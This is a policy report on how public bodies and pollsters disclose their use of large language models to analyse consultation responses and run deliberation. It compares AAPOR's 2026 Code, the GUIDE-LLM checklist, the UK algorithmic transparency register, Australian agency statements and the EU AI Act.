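# Disclosing the use of AI models in public consultations, opinion research and citizen deliberation

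## How AI models enter public consultation and deliberation

In a public consultation, a government or other public body publishes proposals and invites anyone with an interest to comment before it decides. In an opinion poll, pollsters question a sample of people to estimate what a larger population thinks. In a citizens' assembly, a smaller group meets, hears evidence, discusses an issue and makes recommendations. Each of these leaves the organizer (the body that runs the exercise and is responsible for its report) with a large amount of text to turn into findings. Organizers now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for part of that work, mostly to sort written submissions and draft summaries. Some also use them to interview people or moderate discussion.

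AI models are entering public consultation mainly because of the volume of responses. The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), and some draw more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator, a unit that builds AI tools inside government, gives a lower figure of about 500 on its web page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* and estimates that manual analysis costs up to £100,000 per consultation. Its own tool, Consult, has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, and the UK Government's *Innovation and prototyping* page sets out a plan to offer it to every central department from 2027. The Department for Transport has used a separate tool to process 200,000 responses, totalling more than 8 million words, by December 2025, according to its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0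 Evaluation* (2025).

Some of these exercises inform major decisions. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost the government put at £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results (Stokel-Walker, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, 2026). The review informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales (Horton, *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, 2025). Nobody has a full count of such uses. In February 2026 a UK minister told Parliament that no single mandatory mechanism counts the AI tools in government (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

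### Terms

A large language model ("model" for short) is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to instructions. The company or group that trains it is the provider. According to the Department for Transport, the provider usually first trains the model on vast amounts of curated text, then adjusts it, partly with feedback from human raters, to make its answers helpful, safe and in line with human values. The provider largely decides what counts as helpful or safe.

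A prompt is the instructions and material that someone gives a model for one task. In a consultation, it might contain the question, fifty responses and a request to list the distinct points in them. A system prompt gives a model standing instructions for a whole task or conversation, and participants usually don't see it. An AI interviewer's system prompt might set the tone, the subjects to avoid and how hard to press for a reason. The same prompt can produce different output on different runs, so the Department for Transport averaged the results of its theme-finding tests over five runs.

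Providers also set content policies, which cover what customers may use the models for and what the models may say. A model specification is the provider's published statement of how its models should behave, including on contested political questions. A content filter is separate software that blocks or flags text on its way into or out of a model. In a refusal, the model itself declines to carry out a task or process a text. An organizer who finds submissions missing needs to know whether a filter or a refusal was responsible, because changing a setting may fix the first and changing the prompt or model may fix the second.

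### One submission, from upload to minister

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025) gives enough detail to trace how a single submission was processed. Between March and June 2025, the department asked 17 free-text questions about reforms to disability benefits. It analyzed the answers with Consult.

Without AI, analysts read a subset of responses, agree on a list of common themes, and train a team to read every response and mark which themes it raises. Consult follows the same steps but automates the two slowest.

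Suppose a respondent answers Question 1, on how the benefit system could support people to try work without fear of losing money. She says that some people will never be well enough to work. She also says that some who are well enough can't get to a job because the last bus leaves at five. Officials upload all 8,090 answers to the question, including hers.

Consult next generates themes by working through all the responses to the question and producing a long list of topics. Its code is public, and its page on PyPI, an index of software packages, describes five stages, each with a specialized prompt. One prompt draws themes from batches of responses, another merges themes that overlap, and another standardizes the wording. At this point, the bus could become a theme called "transport" or be lost in a broader theme about the availability of jobs.

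Officials then approve the list of themes. At the Department for Work and Pensions, policy teams shortened the list and could add, modify, split or combine themes. They sometimes kept a less common theme because they thought it particularly important. The Department for Transport lets its reviewers remove themes they consider unimportant for policy. A person may well decide whether a theme stays on the list, and an account of the process that covered only the software would omit that decision.

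In theme mapping, the model assigns each response to one or more themes on the agreed list. The respondent's first point fits a theme on the final list, "Recognise that not everyone can work". If the list has nothing on transport, the model can at most record that her second point fell outside the themes. The Incubator for AI tested this step and found that Consult's theme assignments matched a human reviewer's more closely than two reviewers' assignments matched each other, though the reviewers were correcting Consult's answers rather than assigning themes from scratch.

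The results go to a dashboard, where officials can filter responses by theme or type of respondent and still open her original words. The published report is much less detailed. For each question, a table lists the ten most frequent themes and a row called "Other", which combines rarer themes with answers that did not address the question. "Not everyone can work" accounts for 1,116 responses (13.8%) and "Other" for 2,616 (32.4%). In the table for the last question, "Other" reaches 63.8%. A minister who reads only the tables cannot tell how much of "Other" is rarer themes and how much is answers that did not address the question.

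The department counted 47,983 responses, but more than two-thirds of them did not answer its questions. Of these, 32,788 came from one campaigning platform that had run its own surveys of its members. Officials analyzed the platform's responses apart from the rest, using separate lists of themes.

In live deliberation, the same steps can take place within one meeting. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes a product called Dembrane. Participants record their small-group discussions on their phones, and the software transcribes the recordings and identifies themes while everyone is still in the room. Participants can then dispute the software's interpretation, which the benefits respondent could not do.

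### The chain behind the result

There are usually several parties between the provider and the person who decides. In the transport case, Google trains the Gemini models and hosts them on its Vertex AI service, according to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*. The department built its tool on these models with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. The department is also the organizer, so it can see most of the tool's settings. The Department for Work and Pensions was one step further from the provider, since it used Consult, which another part of government had built.

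Many organizers will get the model indirectly, through a platform vendor, a firm whose consultation, survey or discussion software has another company's model built in. The vendor may have chosen the model and written the system prompt, and the organizer may never have asked about either. Participants come next and see a submission form, and decision-makers come last and receive a summary. Each party in this chain tends to know less about the model than the one before it.

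The model side of this chain can alter the result at five points.

The choice of model can affect how many themes an analysis finds. The Department for Transport cites a test by Francis and colleagues (2024), who asked 20 models to find themes that people had already identified in sets of responses. The models found between 46% and 80% of those themes. An organizer who had picked the weakest model would have lost over half the themes before any official saw a list, though newer models may differ less.

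*Change of version.* A model version is the fixed release that produced an output, and a provider can replace it without changing the product's name. When the Department for Transport changed or upgraded models during development, its staff had to rework their prompts and evaluate them again. If the version changed unnoticed during an analysis, different systems would sort the early and late submissions. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that sudden model changes were one of several ways a supplier could change decisions.

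*Instructions.* The prompt determines what the model looks for. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that councils tried a tool called PlanAI and found that some of its first thematic reports did not distinguish between issues raised by many people and those raised by few, so the tool needed adjustment. The Department for Transport has its tool search separately for rare points with high policy relevance, which it calls "golden insights". A prompt that asked only for the main themes would probably miss these.

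*Provider policies* are harder to observe. If a provider trains its model to stay neutral on contested questions, the model might turn an angry submission into a mild one. This is plausible but has not been measured; none of the four research questions in the Incubator for AI's evaluation concerned it. The effect would also be hard to distinguish from an organizer's preference for mild language.

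*Blocked inputs.* A content filter or a model's refusal can keep a submission out of the analysis. In the benefits consultation, 2,037 answers to Question 2 mentioned worsening mental health, and a filter meant to catch talk of self-harm could block the most serious of these. Such a loss would be hard to spot from the published figures. The Department for Work and Pensions reports 12,526 responses to the question, but its percentages are correct only if the total was about 11,470. Blank answers or a mistake could explain the difference, and nothing suggests that a filter caused it. The department gives no reason beside the table, and readers cannot work one out.

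*AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes work in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle tested four ways of using language models on 63 United Nations texts. They found no technical criterion for choosing among the four, so someone has to weigh speed, cost, depth and oversight, and that choice shapes the evidence.

### A Canadian case

Canada's industry ministry, ISED, consulted the public on a new national AI strategy in October 2025. More than 11,300 people and organizations gave 64,600 responses to 26 questions, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). The ministry used a commercial survey platform, SimpleSurvey, and its own system, which sorted responses and generated text with models from four companies: Gemini Flash from Google, Claude Haiku from Anthropic, GPT-5 nano from OpenAI and Command A from Cohere. Staff reviewed the output at several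 stages. ISED acknowledged that it had paraphrased some of the system's text in the report and copied some of it directly.

ISED disclosed a good deal but left large gaps. Several releases share the names "Claude Haiku" and "Gemini Flash", so its list does not identify the versions. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* notes that ISED did not give its prompts or explain how it measured the 90% success rate it reported for sorting. ISED also did not state how many respondents held each view, as the British benefits report does despite its "Other" rows.

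Outsiders could still check part of the result because ISED had published some of the source material. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, gave the 32 reports from the government's expert task force to ChatGPT and Perplexity and compared their summaries with the official one. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) concludes that the government had softened the experts' advice, for instance by leaving out their complaints that it was slow. His comparison is weakened by the fact that his summaries also came from models, under his own prompts. He could check both his summaries and the official one against the original reports, but he could not tell whether the softening came from ISED's models, its prompts or its staff. Journalists also analyzed the public responses from the published data file, and BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* describes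 a pronounced tension between hopes for economic gain and fear of the risks. ISED had also reported that stakeholders were divided, but gave no numbers.

### Who reads a disclosure

Before they write, participants need a short statement of what the model will do with their words, whether a person will also read them, and what choice they have. Most would have little use for a list of model versions. MHCLG Digital reports that Greater Cambridge's planning service let people opt out of AI summaries in its latest local plan consultation, and that about 5% did so and had their responses analyzed by officers by hand.

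A decision-maker needs to know how far to rely on the summary. The Department for Transport advises its staff to write "a dominant view was" rather than give an exact percentage, because analysts make coding errors and because consultation respondents are self-selected and do not represent the public. A minister should also know what the tool does not do. PlanAI, for example, does not weight views or make recommendations, and MHCLG Digital says councils must make that clear.

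Outside checkers, such as journalists, academics or campaign groups, need the most information: model versions, prompts, settings, the themes before and after officials edited them, the number of submissions at every step and, where privacy allows, the submissions themselves. Most of this would not interest ministers and would confuse respondents, so one notice is unlikely to serve everybody.

Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies the UK Parliament, described the question of what an organizer must disclose about the model to Stokel-Walker as a matter of "what will be declared when and how in the process". Whether disclosure is enough is a harder question. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* sets a standard that goes beyond disclosure, under which people could trace a summary back to the evidence and contest how it represents them. If a filter has dropped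 someone's submission, a note in an annex can disclose this, but the submission is still missing from the count.

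## What the polling profession requires pollsters to disclose

Pollsters faced a similar problem long before language models existed. Readers can't tell from a poll's published percentages who answered, how the pollster worded the question, or how much the pollster adjusted the answers afterwards. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters and survey researchers, has a code of ethics that lists the facts a pollster must publish with a result. In 2026 its members extended that list to cover AI.

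### The Transparency Initiative

AAPOR's Code binds the association's individual members. Since October 2014, organizations such as polling firms and university survey centers have been able to adopt the same disclosure rules by joining AAPOR's Transparency Initiative and promising to publish a set list of facts with every result. AAPOR does not judge the quality or rigor of participants' methods, as Johnson explained in *AAPOR’s Polling Transparency Initiative Officially Launches*. A participant can run a poor poll and stay in good standing if it describes the poll fully, so readers have to judge the quality of the results themselves.

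To join AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative*, an organization submits two of its survey reports and signs an agreement that the staff who release reports know the rules. Two committee members compare the reports with the list and suggest changes, which the applicant can make before resubmitting. After that, according to the initiative's page, the committee checks every year that the organization still wants to belong and reviews two recent reports every two years. Members can use any format, but they must publish the main facts with the findings and provide further details within 30 days of a request. A member that hired a subcontractor to collect the data must ask it for the facts.

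AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Update* (2020) reported that the initiative had close to 100 members. AAPOR's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) counted 84, including four organizations that had joined in the past year. Joining has been free since 2017, so fees don't explain the decline.

The committee completed 37 of the two-yearly reviews in the past year. AAPOR reported that in the 2019 round most members passed cleanly, 11 passed with minor suggestions and two had to make major revisions. One common mistake was in reporting weighting, which means counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample resembles the population. Members named the variables they had used but not the source of the population figures.

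Reviewers check that the report includes each required fact, but AAPOR's description of the process doesn't mention comparing those facts with the pollster's own records. If a firm falsely claimed that its researchers had checked an AI system's work, the report would probably pass.

### Complaints and penalties

The Initiative's page explains how reviewers help members fix their reports but mentions no penalty for failing a review. Penalties come through a separate complaints procedure under the Code.

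Anyone can file a complaint with AAPOR against a member or a non-member. The head of AAPOR's standards committee then has 45 days to decide whether the complaint warrants action. If the complaint is about missing disclosure, the committee head can ask the pollster for the missing facts, and supplying them may end the case. Otherwise AAPOR's governing council can vote for a full investigation by a committee of three to five members. A member who broke the Code risks private or public censure, suspension or expulsion, while a non-member risks only censure. The files stay confidential, and if the council decides on a private censure, it tells the complainant only that it will take no public action.

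AAPOR has used this power against a firm that withheld its methods. After most polls of the 2008 Democratic primary in New Hampshire wrongly pointed to a win for Barack Obama, AAPOR asked pollsters how they had worked. It spent more than a year trying to get information from Strategic Vision, which was not a member, and then publicly found the firm in violation of the Code (Research Live, *AAPOR calls out Strategic Vision over poll disclosure*). The firm's chief executive threatened to sue but dropped the idea, and about six months after the ruling the firm published another statewide poll (Research Live, 2010). AAPOR could likewise publicly criticize a government department that hid how it had analyzed a consultation, but could not make it disclose anything.

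### The Code as amended in June 2026

The previous list, AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Disclosure Elements* (2021), did not mention AI. AAPOR showed members a draft revision in March 2026, changed it in response to their comments and put it to a vote that closed on 26 May, according to its *Your Vote Matters* (2026). Of those who voted, 96% approved. AAPOR also announced in a summary for voters (2026) that it would replace the Code's fixed five-year review cycle with more frequent reviews, because AI's role in the field is changing so fast.

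The adopted text, AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), lists 12 items that researchers must disclose with their results. Under item 12, which is new, a researcher who used AI to collect or process data must disclose what task it did (such as interviewing, cleaning data or coding answers) and at which steps people checked its work. Coding means assigning answers to categories, as theme mapping does in a consultation. If the researcher doesn't know either fact, they must say so in the report.

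Two older items now also apply to AI. Item 3 covers question wording and instructions to interviewers and moderators, and the 2026 text adds instructions to chatbots. An AI interviewer's system prompt is such an instruction, so on a plain reading the pollster must publish it. Under Item 10, on data processing, if the researcher automated the coding, the report must name the software or AI platform and specify "the parameters or decision rules". A prompt that tells a model how to sort answers is probably a decision rule, though the Code doesn't define the term.

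Some firms now sell synthetic responses, which a model generates to imitate what people might answer. The Code also bars researchers from calling a set of these a poll or a survey. If researchers mix synthetic responses with human ones, they must tell readers that not all the participants were human, explain how they generated the synthetic ones and give the number of human responses.

Neither item 10 nor item 12 requires the model version, so a pollster could name the platform as "ChatGPT" and give no further detail. A pollster who had tested nothing could meet the requirement on human checking by linking to the platform provider's own validation documents. Item 8 is stricter about human coders, requiring the pollster to report how many there were, whether anyone measured how well they agreed, and the result.

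AAPOR's March draft would also have required researchers who had not used AI to say so. The drafters wanted such negative statements so that readers could tell whether a researcher had not done something or had only not mentioned it. The final Code keeps this rule for weighting, payments to participants and quality control, but not for AI. A poll report that doesn't mention AI may therefore come from a pollster who didn't use it or from one who didn't disclose it.

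Pollsters must disclose all of this when they publish the results, and AAPOR expects them to make a reasonable effort to let readers find it without searching through several links. They must disclose other facts only on request, within 30 days. These include a description of the machine learning behind any automated coding, the training and supervision of human coders, how the pollster recruited and maintained any standing panel of respondents, enough detail to replicate a statistical model, and a summary of what happened to each record in the sample, from which outsiders can calculate the response rate. Researchers should also share their data on request, with identifying details removed, but they can withhold it for up to a year.

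### The task force's two tiers

Two days after voting opened, AAPOR (2026) released its AI task force's report. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) is more detailed than the Code and divides disclosures about AI into required and enhanced ones. The required disclosures were put to members as part of the proposed Code. The enhanced ones are voluntary, though the task force urges journals to require them.

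Researchers must disclose their use of AI when it interviewed people, stood in for respondents or analyzed data. AI that helped write the questions or the report is generally exempt. The researchers name the task, describe in plain language what the AI did, say whether and how people checked it, and give the number of human respondents. A few sentences are enough. The task force advises against reporting how many AI "instances" took part, since that number depends on technical details such as batching and gives readers little idea of how good the data are.

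The enhanced disclosures are much more specific:

- how the researcher reached the model: directly, through the provider's own chatbot, or inside another company's platform
- the dates of use
- memory, meaning whether earlier exchanges could influence later ones
- the model's name and version, and whether it is open or proprietary
- any fine-tuning (extra training for the survey task) and the data behind it
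- any documents the system looked up while answering
- settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies from run to run
- the prompts, preferably word for word
- system-wide instructions
- the code that ran the model
- known biases, and the reason for choosing this model
- for AI interviews, whether the researcher can release the transcripts

Rothschild and colleagues give two main reasons for the split. First, academics may want to reproduce a study, which requires the model's version, settings and prompts, but most poll readers only need to know enough to spot possible bias and limitations. Second, many researchers don't have the details because they use a model inside a survey platform, whose vendor may not reveal the version or the system prompt. The task force therefore expects every researcher to be able to answer the questions about access, but only some to be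 able to answer those about the model.

The second reason is fair, but the first is weaker than it looks. To explain why AI needs special disclosure, the task force points out that readers know roughly what to expect from "trained call-center staff" but learn very little from "an AI system". They also learn very little if they aren't told the system's name and version. In its note on versions, the task force acknowledges that even a minor update can change a model's outputs and biases, and that readers can't evaluate what the system was likely to do without knowing the version. The required tier is meant to help readers spot bias, and they seem to need this information to do so.

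The tiers don't quite match the Code either. The task force's scheme makes disclosure of prompts and system-wide instructions voluntary and accepts a general description in place of the exact words, but item 3 of the Code requires pollsters to disclose instructions to chatbots. Disclosing settings is also voluntary under the scheme, while item 10 requires disclosure of "parameters" for automated coding. One of the task force's model statements, for a telephone poll in which AI did the interviews and a first round of coding, explains how researchers monitored the interviews and corrected the codes. It names no AI product and leaves further detail to a linked document, so a pollster who copied it without naming the product somewhere would break item 10. The Code is the safer guide where the two differ, because it binds members and the report does not.

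The rule on unknowns may be the most useful part of the report for anyone who buys software from a vendor. Rothschild and colleagues say researchers should answer every item on the checklist or explain why they can't. If the vendor won't reveal the model, the researcher says so and can skip the questions about versions and prompts, so readers at least learn that the information is missing. However, an organizer could answer "unknown" to every important question about the model and still complete the form.

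Only the vendors can fix that, and the task force has no power over them. Its report asks platform vendors to document where AI operates in their software, including places the customer can't see, such as a filter that flags poor-quality answers. For each use, they should give the model's name, version and type, how the platform accesses it, and whether anyone trains it on respondents' data. Ideally the software would export all this automatically. The report also asks companies that sell access to survey respondents to explain how they know those respondents are real people. Researchers should weigh a vendor's secrecy alongside its price when choosing a platform. A government that runs hundreds of consultations a year has more bargaining power than most pollsters, and it could write these requests into its contracts.

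### What carries over to consultations

An organizer could adopt items 3, 10 and 12 almost unchanged. Canada's consultation on its AI strategy would have met most of item 12, because the ministry described its models' tasks and its staff's reviews. It would probably have fallen short on item 10 because the ministry did not publish its prompts. The ministry also reported a success rate without explaining it, which left readers with little idea of how good the checking was.

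AAPOR's rules for content analysis, the systematic study of existing texts, fit a consultation better than its rules for surveys do. The researcher must publish the scheme for categorizing the texts, the criteria for including or excluding them, and whether AI helped to select, code or analyze them. For the UK's disability benefits consultation, that would mean publishing every theme on the final lists, including those that the report's tables put under "Other". The counterpart to the 30-day rule on sample records would be a summary of what happened to each submission, which might have explained the gap of about a thousand answers in one of that consultation's tables.

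The rules on sampling mostly don't apply to consultations, because respondents select themselves, so there is no sample to weight and no margin of error to report. But when a poll uses a sample of volunteers, the Code requires pollsters to say so, to give no measure of precision unless a documented model supports it, and to explain what this means for conclusions about the wider population. Consultation reports could include the same statement.

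Self-selection also changes how much a lost response matters. If software drops five random answers from a poll of 1,000 people, the percentages hardly move. If it drops five responses to a consultation, one of them might be from the only person who pointed out that a proposal breaks an existing law. So a disclosure rule that is strict enough for polls can be too loose for consultations, where officials are also looking for arguments and facts they hadn't thought of.

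A pollster can reasonably take 30 days to answer a request and a year to share the data, because a decision rarely depends on the poll. But a minister might act on a consultation within weeks. If the prompts and the record of submissions are released after that, outsiders can criticize the decision but are unlikely to change it. An organizer who borrows the Code should probably disclose at once much of what it allows 30 days for.

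Polling's rules also treat human oversight as a safeguard. Rothschild and colleagues describe it as a critical protection against errors by AI. In a consultation, the people overseeing the model often work for the department whose proposal is under discussion. The officials who edited the themes in the benefits consultation may have had good reasons, but their review is less reassuring than an independent pollster's would be. An organizer would need to disclose both that the output was reviewed and what the reviewers changed.

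### GUIDE-LLM and the remaining gaps

Academics in neighboring fields have written a stricter checklist, *GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie, Crockett and colleagues, 2026), for behavioral and social scientists who use language models in their studies. Its main list includes the exact model version, rather than a label as vague as "GPT-4", along with the exact prompts, settings, memory and system-wide instructions. Researchers who refined a prompt during the study should describe how, since someone who keeps rewording a prompt until the results look right can produce almost any finding.

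*GUIDE-LLM* also includes an item that AAPOR's lists lack, under which researchers disclose any funding, free access to models, investments or jobs that link them to a company with a financial interest in language models. AAPOR's Code covers only the sponsor and the source of funds. The *GUIDE-LLM* item would suit some consultations well. For example, Canada used models from four companies to analyze views on its AI strategy, and all four had an interest in what that strategy would be.

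| Fact | AAPOR's Code | Rothschild and colleagues | *GUIDE-LLM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done by AI | Required | Required | Main list |
| Human checking | Required | Required | Main list |
| Exact model version | No item | Enhanced | Main list |
| Prompts | Required for chatbots, probably for automated coding | Enhanced | Main list |
| Settings | Required for automated coding | Enhanced | Main list |
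| Ties to AI companies | Sponsor and funder only | No item | Main list |
| Provider's content policy | No item | No item | No item |
| Inputs blocked or refused | Partly, as data exclusions | No item | Partly, as null responses or excluded data |

All three lists are weakest on the last two rows. Neither of the task force's tiers has an item for the provider's content policy. The closest is the enhanced item on known biases. A researcher who had noticed a model toning down angry answers could report it there, but one who hadn't looked for the problem would have nothing to report, even if the provider had published a policy that made it likely.

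Both tiers also lack an item for refused inputs. Item 10 of the Code requires researchers to discuss "other data exclusions", and an answer that a filter blocked is an exclusion in the ordinary sense. But AAPOR's examples are exclusions the researcher chose to make, such as removing people who rushed through the survey. A pollster might not think to include answers that the software dropped, or might not know about them. The task force's model statements give pollsters little reason to check. In one, an AI system flags suspicious responses to a web survey and researchers decide which to remove. The statement gives the final number of respondents, 1,000, but not how many the researchers removed.

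*GUIDE-LLM* comes a little closer, because its main list covers how researchers handled null responses, which is one form a refusal could take, and whether they excluded any data as a result. It names content filters only in an optional item on ethics, as a safeguard against harmful output. An organizer could complete that item by describing its filter as a protection for participants, without reporting how many submissions the filter had blocked.

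## What government algorithm registers and AI laws require

AAPOR can't force a government department to disclose anything, but governments have written some disclosure rules of their own. Several keep an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithmic tools they use, with standard fields describing each one. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has also required organizations to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and, in some cases, when they are reading AI-generated text.

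### The UK register

The UK's register is a collection of records on GOV.UK that follow a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Public bodies have used the template since 2022, and the government made it mandatory for departments in February 2024. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out the detailed rules that December.

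The duty covers all departments and any arm's-length bodies (agencies that work at some distance from ministers) that provide public services or routinely deal with the public. The rollout began with 17 departments, including the Department for Transport and the Department for Work and Pensions. The standard is only a recommendation for the rest of the public sector, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. The councils that tried PlanAI on their local plans therefore don't have to register it.

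A department must publish a record for any tool that has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect" or interacts directly with the public. It isn't clear whether consultation tools qualify. Under the policy, a tool can have a public effect if it processes what people have submitted, including consultation submissions. But the government intends the duty to cover decisions about particular people or groups, not analytical models that support broad policy-making, which is what most consultations inform.

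An annex to the policy gives examples of tools in scope, including a language model that analyzes text from the public, as in a consultation, and summarizes it for decision-makers. The UK government reasons that such a tool affects the decision, and that it also interacts with the public because it does the first analysis of what they wrote.

The same annex excludes ad hoc use of language models, such as civil servants using Microsoft Copilot to summarize internal meetings, which the government says involves no significant decision and no contact with the public. The annex doesn't address an official who pastes 200 consultation responses into Copilot and asks for the main points. This fits the phrase "ad-hoc usage", even though the government's reason for the exclusion doesn't apply. The gap matters most for small consultations, since few teams would set up a dedicated tool for 200 responses.

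Each record has two tiers. The guidance in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) illustrates them with an invented case, a council's software for allocating secondary school places. Tier 1 is for the general public and gives the tool's name, a short description, a web link and a contact address. Tier 2 is for journalists, campaign groups and other officials who want more detail, and it has five parts:

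- ownership: the organization, the team, the senior person accountable for the tool, and the role of each outside supplier
- rationale: what the tool is for, its benefits, what it replaced and which alternatives the team considered
- decision-making: how the tool fits into the decision, what people review, how often staff use it, how they train for it and how anyone can appeal
- technical details: the structure of the system, the data behind it, and each model's name, version, task, inputs, outputs, type and measured performance
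- risks: impact assessments, known risks and what the team has done about them

The version field improves on AAPOR's Code, which has no such item. In other ways the template fits older kinds of software better than language models. The important choices in the school software are its rules for ranking applicants, which the example describes under "model architecture". In a consultation tool, many of the equivalent choices are in the prompts. But the guidance accepts the model's type as the minimum answer, so a team could fill in the architecture field with only the word "transformer", the type of model behind most chatbots. The example has no technical field for prompts, settings or content filters, though a thorough team could describe them under the system's structure or its risks.

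UK government departments can leave out of a record whatever they could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act. Staff are supposed to imagine that someone has requested the complete record under the Act. If they would release only part of it, they publish that part and describe the rest more broadly or omit it. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing, which the government expects to be rare. The government recommends marking a missing field "EXEMPT" and giving a reason, so that readers can see that something was left out.

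The most likely reason to withhold information about a consultation tool is to protect a supplier's commercial secrets. The government warns departments against using the exemption for such secrets too broadly and wants them to tell suppliers in the invitation to tender what they will have to reveal. It also gives departments some freedom over how much technical detail to include, so a supplier who objects to publishing a prompt may not need an exemption.

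A record is due once a tool reaches the pilot stage. The scope policy names only the tool's retirement as an event that requires a team to update its record, and it doesn't mention model upgrades. If a department upgraded the model behind a registered tool and reworked its prompts, as the Department for Transport did while developing its own tool, the published record would be wrong until someone corrected it.

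### How well departments follow the UK rules

The penalties for leaving a tool off the register are weak. One means of enforcement is central control over technology spending. Under the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a department seeking approval for a project rated high for risk and importance must explain how it will meet the publishing requirement. If it doesn't intend to meet the requirement, it must say why, but the government won't automatically reject the request.

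The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* reported in May 2025 that 26 records from central government and 10 from devolved and local bodies had been published over the previous few months. Calculating a compliance rate would also require a count of the tools that ought to have records, which apparently nobody has.

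Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall (2025), in *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, cite a late 2024 Guardian report that many UK departments had failed to list their AI use on the government's register. They think disclosure had improved slightly by October 2025, but many high-risk systems that civil society groups had identified were still missing. These groups can only find tools that leave some public trace. A consultation tool usually leaves one if the department mentions it in its published response, so an outsider could compare these responses with the register.

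### Australia's agency-wide statements

Australia's rules apply to agencies rather than to individual tools. Most federal agencies had to publish an AI transparency statement on their websites by February 2025, explaining how they use AI, in which areas and with what safeguards. There is no penalty for not publishing a statement, and no central list of them.

Two teams have looked for these statements. Bello y Villarino and colleagues, law researchers at the University of Sydney, worked with the federal information commissioner's office to search 224 agencies' sites, using automated tools, targeted web searches and manual checks. They found only 29 statements easily, and a deeper search brought the total to 101, or about 45% of the agencies. That figure understates compliance, because the 224 included defense, intelligence and corporate bodies for which a statement is only recommended.

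*The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) left those bodies out. In November 2025 the team searched the websites of 173 agencies that had to comply, also found 101 statements, and confirmed that 72 agencies had none. The resulting rate of 58% is probably fairer, although their method would miss a statement with an unusual title. The 29 may matter more to the public, since few people would search as hard as either team did.

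Pan and colleagues then sorted all 2,923 sentences in the statements by subject. Every statement covered compliance with regulations, in an average of eight passages, and 92% described some form of monitoring. Only 74% discussed how the agency's AI affects the public, and 41% defined what the agency meant by AI. Some agencies defined it narrowly. The tax office, for example, doesn't count software that follows fixed rules, so a statement using that definition might not mention a keyword counter that sorted submissions.

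The statements are short, with a median of 498 words, but hard to read. On a standard readability formula, they require roughly a college education, about the same as the privacy policies of mobile apps, which are nearly nine times as long. Pan and colleagues also had GPT-5 score each statement on four aspects of plain language. The average was 1.55 out of 4, slightly below the 1.84 for other Australian government documents. This second result is less convincing because the model gave every statement zero for simple wording and flagged words as ordinary as "prepare", and a human checked only ten of its assessments.

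Vagueness about human oversight is a more serious problem for anyone trying to judge a consultation. Agencies that deal with vulnerable people commonly promise that a human makes the final decision. Pan and colleagues found that the statements generally don't explain how this oversight works, such as how staff review the software's output or how often they overrule it. A respondent reading such a promise wouldn't know whether an official would read her submission or only look at a chart that included it.

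Small agencies often use a larger department's systems and refer to its policies. The departments that serve Australia's Senate and House of Representatives both rely on a third department for their technology, so a reader must combine several documents to learn what either one does with AI. The same could happen in the UK with Consult, which one part of government built and others use.

The US has the strictest written rule of the three countries. Federal agencies must assess their AI systems and register them publicly. According to Bello y Villarino and colleagues, an agency that fails to do so must stop using the system. A department under that rule would have a strong reason to complete these steps, but not necessarily to do them well.

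### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act contains the EU's main transparency duties for AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page confirms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems. It replaced only one paragraph of Article 50, on codes of practice, as shown in the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

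The only delay is for the machine-readable marks that providers must put in AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marks are meant for software, so they do little for someone reading a printed consultation report.

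Under the Act, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then puts it on the market or into use under their own name. The term therefore covers more than companies that train models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a public authority that builds its own chatbot. A "deployer" is a body that uses an AI system under its own authority. An organizer that analyzes submissions with a model is a deployer, and it can also be a provider.

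If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A department that builds its own AI interviewer has this duty, but if it buys one sold under a platform vendor's name, the duty falls on the vendor. The notice must be easy to see and understand, and people must get it by the start of their first conversation. The European Commission rules out notices that appear only in a manual or in terms of use that people rarely read. In a citizens' assembly with an AI moderator, a clause in the joining papers would probably not be enough.

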